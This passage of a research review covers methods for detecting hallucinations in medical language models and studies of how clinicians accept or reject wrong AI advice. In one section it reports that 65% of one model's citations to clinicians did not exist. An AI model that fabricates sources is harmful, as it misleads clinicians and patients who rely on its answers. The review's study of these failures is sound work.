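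*Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) is the main medical test of the method. GPT-4o answered questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists ten times each, and the researchers compared semantic entropy with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's tokens were. They conclude that semantic entropy is a valuable safeguard, but they also report that the grouping by meaning succeeded in only 30% of cases. This is a serious weakness, because a score based on wrong groups may still be higher for difficult questions but no longer measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A clinician also could not use the groups to see which competing recommendations the model gave.

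### Token probabilities

A detector can use the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens without asking the question again. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, set out the standard scores. The simplest is the negative log-likelihood:

score of a token = −ln p(token)

A token with a probability of 0.98 scores 0.02, and one with a probability of 0.3 scores 1.20. The detector then takes the average or maximum score over the whole answer. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average score.

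The choice between average and maximum matters in medicine, where the dangerous part of an answer may be a single number. Suppose a 20-token answer has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.98 and a dose with a probability of 0.3. The average score is only 0.08, which gives a perplexity of 1.08, close to the minimum of 1. The maximum is 1.20, which is the dose's score. But the maximum also rises when the model is uncertain only about wording. If a model is equally likely to write "cefalexin" and "cephalexin", the token scores 0.69, even though both spellings refer to the same drug.

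Models that read images can also answer confidently without using the image. In an example from Hoche and colleagues, a model asked about the colour of a blue orange in a picture may answer "orange" because that is the usual answer in its training text. In radiology, the same error could produce a normal-sounding report for an abnormal scan.

Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain*, try to detect this with a method called CEBaG. The model writes an answer to a question about a medical image. The software then calculates the probability of that same answer twice, once with the image and once without it, and combines the results:

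CEBaG = σ × (1 + |G| / L)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the tokens' log-probabilities when the model has the image, G is how much the image changes the log-probability of the whole answer, and L is the number of tokens. If σ is 0.8 and the image changes the log-probability of a five-token answer by 2, the score is 0.8 × (1 + 2/5) = 1.12. A higher score means a higher risk of hallucination.

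Asadi and colleagues tested CEBaG on four medical models with questions about X-rays, other scans and pathology images, 16 combinations in all. Its average AUROC was 0.679, compared with 0.574 for semantic entropy and 0.596 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to images. The plain average of the token probabilities scored 0.513, barely better than guessing. CEBaG was the best method in 13 of the 16 combinations. But at an AUROC of 0.679, when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, it still gives the right answer the higher risk score about a third of the time.

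The comparison with and without the image is also probably not what makes CEBaG work. Using σ alone gives an average AUROC of 0.670, so the image term adds less than 0.01. The reasoning behind that term is unclear too. Asadi and colleagues describe weak sensitivity to the image as a sign of hallucination, but their formula gives a higher score to answers that the image strongly affects.

Another approach tests how hard it is to push a model away from its answer. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) block a model's first answer and make it write a different one. A model that had answered "Paris" to a question about the capital of France kept returning to it, even as "Par-ee". When asked which US state was last to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition, a model changed its answer from Mississippi to Utah after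 two rejections. A trained classifier uses this resistance to score the risk of hallucination. The method needs two answers instead of ten, but Abdeen and colleagues tested it on trivia questions, not medical ones.

### Classifiers trained on a model's internal states

A detector can also learn which patterns in a model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes at each layer) tend to accompany wrong answers. Developers run the model on questions with known answers, save its hidden states, and label each response right or wrong. They then fit a classifier, often called a probe, to predict the label from the hidden states. The simplest probe is a logistic regression, like the sepsis formula, but its inputs are thousands of hidden-state values instead of lactate and heart rate.

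*MAGIC* (Acharya, Oli and colleagues, 2026) uses attention weights instead of hidden states. These weights determine how much each part of the image and the question contributes to the next token. The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated the weights are. It is 0 when every part gets equal weight and close to 1 when a few parts get almost all of it. In hallucinated answers, attention to the image tended to be more spread out. A logistic regression combines the coefficients from all the model's layers into one risk score.

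MAGIC and CEBaG share two test sets and two models, which gives a rough idea of what training on labelled answers adds.

| Images | Model | AUROC of CEBaG (no training) | AUROC of MAGIC (trained on labelled answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | MedGemma-4B | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Radiology | LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Pathology | MedGemma-4B | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Pathology | LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.78 | 0.86 |

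The comparison is loose because the pathology samples differ, but the trained detector did better in all four cases. On a third set, of endoscopy images, MAGIC's AUROC was 0.85 for MedGemma and 0.89 for LLaVA-Med. Measuring concentration does not seem to be the main reason for these results, because other classifiers trained on attention weights came within about 0.015 of MAGIC on every test, and one beat it on pathology images.

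Trained detectors may lose their advantage when the questions change. MAGIC was trained and tested on the same kinds of images and questions. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe on one set of questions and used it on another, its performance fell. This is distribution shift in the detector itself, and a hospital may not notice it because the detector's scores still look plausible.

Probes could in principle catch errors that semantic entropy misses. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a mathematics question. The semantic entropy is therefore low, but the model's hidden state resembles those that accompany uncertainty. The example shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are in a large medical system, because the model is very small, with half a billion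 weights.

One type of probe learns to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, so the model doesn't have to generate ten. But because semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers, this training doesn't directly teach the probe to flag a mistake that the model repeats every time.

### Checking claims against a record or guideline

The methods described so far estimate how uncertain a model is. They can't establish whether a patient's chart supports the sentence "no history of bleeding", because a detector needs the chart to check that.

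In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a system that checks a hospital summary against the patient's other notes. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits the summary into individual claims. For each claim, a search program retrieves the most relevant facts from the record. The language model then labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed, and writes a reason.

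In one example, a generated summary stated that a 77-year-old man had been put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, staff had inserted the tube for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported". Only the reason was wrong, so a clinician skimming the summary could easily miss this kind of error.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians labelling each statement. VeriFact agreed with their final, adjudicated labels in up to 92.7% of cases. The highest agreement among the clinicians was 88.5%, and Chung and colleagues infer from this that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician.

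That comparison favours VeriFact because the 88.5% measures how often individual clinicians agreed with each other, whereas the 92.7% measures agreement with a consensus, which has fewer individual mistakes. Most statements were also easy. At least one clinician chose "supported" for 10,835 of them, so a program that accepted nearly everything could score well overall. The clinicians agreed with each other only about a third of the time on statements that at least one of them marked "not supported", which are the ones a detector is meant to find.

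The patient record that VeriFact checks summaries against is also incomplete. The test data contained notes from intensive care but not from other wards or outpatient clinics. A doctor might include something the patient said at the bedside that was never recorded, and VeriFact would find no support for it even if it was true. VeriFact also treats the record's contents as facts about the patient, so it can accept a false statement when the record is wrong.

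*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) organises a patient's record as a graph that links diagnoses, drugs, test results and dates. This helps when the evidence for one sentence is spread over several tables. A fine-tuned model with 14 billion weights then grades each sentence on a scale from strong support to direct contradiction. On 1,103 sentences about 50 patients, it caught 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct. The F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.831, against 0.639 and 0.631 for two earlier approaches.

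However, the researchers built a program to produce the errors in that test. It changed an aspirin dose from 81 mg to 325 mg, for example, or turned "no history of diabetes" into "history of diabetes". Such changes clearly contradict the record, but the errors models make on their own can be vaguer, such as giving the wrong reason for the breathing tube.

For general medical questions, the reference has to be a guideline, a drug label or a trial report. *Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) presents CHECK, a system that compares answers with a database of clinical trials. A language model checks whether the database supports or contradicts each statement. If it does neither, the database has a gap, and a second detector takes over. This detector runs the answer through several language models and measures how uncertain they are about its tokens and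 how much they differ. When one model assigns a high probability to a false statement, the others may assign it a low one.

CHECK reduced hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%. In the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B answered 15 questions about each of 100 trials, and the text it was given varied.

| What the model received | Answers labelled as hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Only the trial's title | 31% |
| The full registry file | 3.6% |
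| A summary prepared for the study | 0.3% |

These figures show how much a good source helps, but they do not compare the same system with and without its detector. Most of the improvement came from giving the model the registry file, since with only a title it had to guess the trial's results.

CHECK's second detector had an AUROC of 0.95 on the trial questions, 0.96 on descriptions of diseases and 0.95 on MedQA, the set of licensing questions that Bedi and colleagues had modified. These are the highest figures for any medical detector described here, but the tests were unusual. On MedQA, the detector had to separate the correct option from the wrong ones supplied with each question. When Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues used its scores to choose among the four options, they chose correctly only 79% of the time, despite the AUROC of 0.95.

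### How tests can flatter a detector

To measure a detector's AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Having experts read thousands of answers is expensive, so many studies use software to label the answers right or wrong. Mistakes in these labels change the detector's measured performance.

ROUGE-L is a common metric for labelling answers as correct or hallucinated. It measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Researchers often label an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3. Suppose the reference is "cefalexin". The correct answer "The best choice for this patient would be cefalexin" scores 0.2, because only one of its nine words matches, so it counts as a hallucination. The wrong answer "Not cefalexin" scores 0.67 and counts as correct.

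*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared two methods of flagging errors, ROUGE and the language model GPT-4o-mini, with human judgment. Three people judged each of 200 answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model. They agreed with 40% of the errors flagged by ROUGE and 74% of those flagged by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE is wrong less often in ordinary use than in this test.

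Re-scoring existing detectors with GPT-4o-mini's labels instead of the ROUGE labels lowered perplexity's AUROC on one set of questions from 0.852 to 0.584, and semantic entropy's from 0.836 to 0.729. With a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy's average AUROC over three question sets hardly changed. Bad labels thus inflated some detectors' scores far more than others, which can reverse the detectors' ranking.

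Answer length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE penalises long answers even when they are right, and many detectors give long answers higher risk scores, so ROUGE and the detectors appear to agree. Repeating the same content within the answers raised the measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 without changing any facts. Wrong answers are in fact longer on average, though. With the better labels, average length across repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.77 and 0.73. A new detector should therefore have to outperform a simple word count. The 2026 evaluation of diversion decoding still used ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3.

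The medical studies have a similar problem. A language model labelled the answers to CHECK's trial questions, although people reviewed a sample. Most of the training examples were either answers based on good summaries, which were mostly true, or answers based on titles alone, which were often false, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise answers written without a source. For a test on realistic health conversations, GPT-4o rewrote its own good answers as hallucinations. When GPT-4o was asked whether each text contained a hallucination, the majority of its five replies was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 98.4% for CHECK. Since GPT-4o could spot nearly all of these errors when asked, they are probably easier to detect than the errors it makes unprompted.

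Both image studies took their labels from GREEN, a model designed to compare radiology reports, and counted any score below 1 as a hallucination. They also used it for pathology or endoscopy questions, which it was not designed for. Liang and colleagues find similarly unclear labels across the field. Papers often don't define what counts as correct, so readers compare AUROCs that measure different things.

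A shared benchmark removes some of these differences. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four main models to 17 datasets, using labels from GPT-4o-mini. No type of detector was best in every test. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average AUROC was 0.66 for all three types: detectors that use only text, those that use token probabilities and those that use internal states. The choice of method within a type mattered much more. Among the detectors that use internal states, individual methods had averages from 0.57 to 0.75.

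The benchmark also contradicts the ranking from Farquhar and colleagues. On question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.63, while the SAPLMA probe scored 0.81. The probe had an advantage because Li and colleagues trained it on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest. They also calculated semantic entropy from five answers instead of ten. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy averaged 0.76 with the same model on other question sets. An AUROC therefore depends on the detector, its settings, the model and the questions, so a hospital can't expect the published figure to hold for its own system.

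None of the 17 datasets is medical. The one closest to writing clinical notes is a set of news summaries, and no detector reached 0.70 on it for any of the four models. Hallucinations might be easier or harder to detect in summaries of patient records, but good results on short factual questions do not show which.

### Cost, access and missed errors

A hospital choosing a detector has to consider what the model's vendor lets it see. Most commercial models run on the vendor's computers and return text, sometimes with token probabilities, but not hidden states. The vendor could run a probe itself, but the hospital could only repeat questions or check claims. CHECK partly avoids this limit by passing the finished text through open models and using their probabilities.

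| Method | Work for each answer | Access to the model | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | About ten more answers, then comparisons of their meanings | Text only | Mistakes that the model repeats every time |
| Token probabilities | Little or none beyond the original answer | Token probabilities | Mistakes written with high confidence |
| Trained probe | Little, once developers have labelled examples and trained it | Hidden states or attention weights | Mistakes unlike those in its training examples |
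| Claim checking | A search and a judgement for every claim | Text only, plus a record or guideline | Mistakes in the source, or facts that the search fails to find |

Semantic entropy can require comparing up to 45 pairs for ten answers, with each pair checked in both directions. That may be acceptable for one question about an antibiotic but not for a summary with 30 claims, each of which needs its own questions and answers. CEBaG needs one answer and two extra calculations. Li and colleagues found that methods based on repeated answers always required more computation than those that reuse a single answer, and that the extra computation often brought little benefit on question answering.

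The methods also miss different errors, so a combination can catch more than any one of them. If a model recommends nitrofurantoin for the woman on warfarin all ten times, semantic entropy is 0, but a check against the drug's label and her kidney test would reveal the mistake. Outdated advice passes claim checking if the guideline in the database is also out of date, but a model trained on newer text might give varying answers, which would raise the semantic entropy.

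None of the four methods reliably finds omissions, because a detector that scores the sentences in a note can't flag a sentence that isn't there. Finding omissions requires starting from the important facts in the record and checking whether each one appears in the note.

### Withholding doubtful answers

A risk score is useful only if something happens when it is high. The software can show a warning, search for more evidence or abstain, which means withholding the answer or passing the case to a person. Two figures describe the result of abstaining:

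coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective error = wrong answers given / questions answered

Suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. The hospital withholds the 200 answers with the highest risk scores, and 60 of these are wrong. Coverage falls to 80%, and the selective error falls from 10% to 40/800, or 5%. Clinicians must then handle 200 questions themselves, including 140 that the model would have answered correctly. A detector no better than chance would withhold about 20 wrong answers and 180 right ones, leaving the selective error at about 10%.

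Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 87.7% of MedQA questions correctly, or 90.9% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Accuracy was above 96% on the 30% of questions with the lowest risk scores from CHECK, and between 70% and 87% on the 40% with the highest. A hospital that wanted an error rate below 4% could therefore let the model answer about three questions in ten, although most of the withheld answers would have been right.

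The researchers used the scores to identify the riskiest 40% of questions, had the model answer each of them 12 times, and took the majority answer. This raised overall accuracy from 90.9% to 92.1%. The model still answers every question, but a majority vote can't correct a mistake that it makes nearly every time.

A system that withholds the answers its detector flags still gives the wrong answers that the detector misses. With semantic entropy, these include all the mistakes the model makes consistently, and having passed a check implies that they are reliable. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) proposes adding a probe trained to predict whether an answer is correct. A logistic regression combines the probe's output with the semantic entropy of ten answers into one risk score. The probe can then flag a wrong answer even when all ten runs agree,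 provided its training examples included similar mistakes.

The remaining difficulty is where to set the threshold. A hospital could try several and choose one that worked on past cases, but that alone gives no guarantee for future cases. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that does give one. In its standard form, it produces a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%:

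1. Clinicians establish the right answers to 99 calibration questions.
2. The software scores how implausible the model finds each right answer.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new question, it lists every candidate answer that scores at or below the cut-off.

If the new question is like the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so the chance that it falls in the first 90 is at least 90%. In general, for n calibration questions and an allowed failure rate α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, because a poor model produces longer lists.

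For the woman on warfarin, the system could answer if the list contained only cefalexin. If the list contained both cefalexin and nitrofurantoin, that would be a reason to send the question to a pharmacist. This is harder with free text because the software first needs a set of candidate answers, for example from repeated runs. If none of the runs produces the right drug, the list can't include it.

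The guarantee is also limited because it applies to the lists for all questions together, not to the answers the system gives. Out of 1,000 questions, about 100 lists may lack the right answer. If the system answers only the 400 questions whose list has a single entry, all 100 failures could be among them, and the selective error (the share of given answers that are wrong) would be 25%. Other versions of the method limit the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, but a system can meet that limit by answering very few questions.

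The 90% is also an average over patients, so the rate can be much lower in a small group, such as those with kidney failure.

Most importantly, the guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Random draws from the same population meet this condition, but it fails if a system for real patients is calibrated on exam questions, or on last year's cases when the guidelines or local resistance patterns have since changed. To keep the guarantee, a hospital would have to calibrate on recent questions from its own clinics, have clinicians establish the right answer to each, and repeat the work whenever its patients, guidelines or model changed.

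## Whether clinicians catch AI errors

A wrong answer that no detector flags goes to a clinician, who may be the last person able to stop it. Whether the clinician catches the error depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. Software simpler than today's also produces this bias. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

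### Justified trust, automation bias and ignored advice

Following a machine is often sensible. Suppose a system and a doctor each choose between two diagnoses. The system is right 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the system is right is

0.95 × 0.25 / (0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75) = 86%

A doctor with no other information should follow the system's recommendation, and she will be wrong about one time in seven without being biased. She shows automation bias if she has a kidney test that rules out nitrofurantoin and prescribes it anyway because the system recommended it, or if the recommendation leads her not to look at the test. Ignoring correct advice is the opposite error. Loss of skill is a separate problem because it affects what a doctor can do without the system.

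Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both kinds of error in one study. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. The published counts imply this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

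| Physician's first answer | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 | 48 (physicians kept their answer in 31) |
| Wrong | 171 (physicians switched to the right answer in 110) | 44 |

Physicians abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the system was wrong, and they failed to take correct advice in 61 of 171. Ignoring good advice therefore led to over three times as many wrong answers as following bad advice did. Their accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but no group reconsidered the questions without the system, so some of that gain may have come from reconsidering alone.

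### Experiments with wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half also saw heat maps as explanations of the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

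| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps' apparent benefit with the biased model was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), a null result that doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in these patients. The maps revealed the fault but clinicians didn't recover from it, and even a faithful explanation can fail to help a reader who doesn't recognise what it means.

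The harm from biased predictions was about four times the benefit from ordinary ones. On these figures, a model shown without explanations would do more harm than good if its bias affected more than about 20% of cases (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)).

Heat maps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

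Wrong advice from a language model also misleads physicians who have had training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in mid-2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. The physicians given these errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician. The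 trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course reduced the harm.

Planting errors in half of the cases also makes deference look worse than it would be in ordinary use. If the system in the earlier calculation were right only 50% of the time, a physician who deferred to it in a disagreement would be right 25% of the time instead of 86%. The physicians had no reason to expect such a high error rate. The trial therefore measures how much damage a wrong recommendation does, and a hospital would still need to know how often the system makes one.

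A system that gets worse over time poses a further problem, because clinicians may have learned to trust it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 participants used an AI system to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy in the experiment was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

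Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them classified each recording before seeing the advice. These unaided answers did not get worse, so by the end they would have done better to ignore the system. Even so, their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. Participants also rejected some good advice, since they scored below the system while it was still 90% accurate. More than a third were final-year medical students, and few real systems would fail so completely within 40 cases.

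Specialists in another experiment handled poor advice much better. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for complicated sepsis cases. Five experts had rated every option beforehand. The AI's single recommendation was optimal in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose optimally in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for unaided decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

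When the AI's recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a similar treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and these choices were far more likely to be optimal than treatments that differed more from the recommendation. But the AI also increased the share of decisions that matched its recommendation exactly, from 8.0% to 26.8%, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. The physicians showed signs of automation bias, though they also corrected much of the bad advice.

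Some apparent deference is coincidence, because a clinician may make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) accounted for this by running the AI even when physicians couldn't see it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant, and most of the agreement would probably have occurred without the visible suggestion. The Kenyan figure for how often clinicians followed harmful advice has no comparison with clinicians who couldn't see the advice.

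Reliance also varies between groups and tasks. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. The same paper describes an earlier study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI. Evidence from actual practice is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could not tell notes by physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from notes by other physicians. This suggests that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's content wholesale, but it does not show whether they caught its errors.

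### Why access to a model can add so little

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 trial in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as search engines and medical references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

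Part of the gap probably comes from differences in prompting. The researchers gave the model the full text of the cases with a prompt they had refined over several attempts. The physicians typed whatever questions they liked, and 29 of the 50 used language models less than once a month or not at all. The scoring may also have favoured the model because it awarded points for listing findings for and against each of three diagnoses. Language models list such findings at length, but physicians short of time may not.

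Another reason is that people don't accept all the good advice they get. In the dermatology study, the system alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), compared with 608 for the physicians using it. The physicians accepted 64% of the correct advice. They would have needed to accept about 85% to match the system, given how often they kept their own right answers.

The 92% comes from three runs through six cases, and clinicians had already taken each patient's history, examined the patient and ordered the tests, so it does not show that GPT-4 could have replaced the physicians.

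Later trials have been more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a second trial by Goh's group, in which GPT-4 improved physicians' scores on patient-care tasks but made them slower. Physicians with GPT-4 did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone. The paper also cites two 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with language models did better on average than those without them on several measures of diagnosis, although the risk of publication bias was substantial. Cusacovich and colleagues point to recent evidence that the gains may depend on structured training or a workflow in which physician and model work through the diagnosis together.

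In a study of Spanish doctors, the right diagnosis was among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The improvement in their first choice was not statistically significant. The doctors without AI could not consult any reference, so the benefit over normal practice is probably smaller. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with the AI's maker.

### Confidence scores, source links and warnings

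A good display would lead clinicians to reject wrong advice without also rejecting correct advice. A general warning that AI can make mistakes may just lower their trust in all of its advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research on general users in which hedged wording made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate.

The best evidence that a warning helps comes from a display that varied with the case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with the model's benchmark accuracy and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation. Each rating had a traffic-light colour and was based on the average rating from three other language models. Three of the six recommendations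 contained planted errors. Physicians who saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Everyone in that group saw both additions, so it isn't clear which one helped. The rating also works only if the other models detect the error, and planted errors may be easier to detect than those a model makes itself, as in the tests of hallucination detectors.

Other changes to the display have had disappointing results:

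- Making participants commit to an answer before seeing the advice did not help in the heart-sound study. In the last ten recordings, those who did so scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the advice first.
- Extra information about an AI tool did not significantly change physicians' confidence in their decisions or their view of the tool's effectiveness in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*.
- Less prescriptive advice did not reduce over-reliance in the sepsis experiment. Physicians chose optimally in 47.9% of decisions when they saw several options to consider and 42.9% when they saw options to avoid, compared with 56.3% for the single recommendation. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant.

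Links to sources should in principle work better because they let a clinician check the claim itself. In the dermatology study, physicians judged whether each passage supported the system's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

| What physicians did | At least one passage seemed to support the system | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
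| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting passage, compared with 65.8% of the others. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can be on the right subject without establishing the claim. For the woman on warfarin, a guideline passage that recommends nitrofurantoin for bladder infections might seem to support prescribing it, even though it doesn't cover patients with failing kidneys.

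The study doesn't prove that the passages caused these changes. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have been more generous. The most worrying figure also rests on only 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose experiments that vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the sources separately. Until someone runs them, it is reasonable to assume that a source link gives clinicians a chance to check an answer, but that hurried clinicians may skip the check or do it badly.

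### Approval by users

If clinicians often miss errors, their satisfaction with a tool is weak evidence that it is correct. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, tested this with five physicians at an Israeli hospital. The physicians put 25 real clinical dilemmas to GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and OpenEvidence, and rated the answers. They then submitted 25 new dilemmas and rated the answers without knowing whether each came from a model or a human researcher. An independent researcher checked whether the cited literature existed and was relevant.

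Physicians gave the models a median rating of 4 out of 5 in both stages. Yet 65% of o1's citations did not exist, while OpenEvidence had no fabricated ones. Physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence, and their satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the quality of citations. They did rate the human answers somewhat higher for reliability, new information and clarity, so their ratings reflected some differences between answers.

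With five raters, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. It also didn't assess whether the advice was medically correct, and an answer with invented references can still recommend the right drug. But a physician who wanted to verify that answer would have had no real sources to check, and the ratings didn't reflect this. The panel ratings that many studies report as a measure of reliability have the same weakness.

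### Experience and loss of skill

Less experienced clinicians seem to gain the most from good advice. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, studied decisions about patients with suspected stroke, such as whether to dissolve a clot with drugs or remove it through an artery. Twelve Chinese physicians reviewed cases randomly assigned to include or omit a language model's recommendation. The researchers compared the physicians' decisions with the final decision of the hospital's multidisciplinary team.

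| Physicians | Right treatment without the model | Right treatment with the model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.1% | 88.6% |
| Junior non-specialists | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| Senior non-specialists | 66.7% | 85.0% |
| Junior specialists | 66.7% | 83.3% |

The improvements were large for a decision in which delay and error can leave a patient disabled, but the two experts showed no statistically significant gain, probably because they were already doing well. The physicians reviewed case files outside the emergency room, and the study did not measure patient outcomes. Wrong advice may also have misled some physicians even though performance improved on average.

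Inexperienced clinicians are also more vulnerable to wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, likewise found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. Hospitals with few specialists may therefore benefit most from a good system but also be harmed most when it fails.

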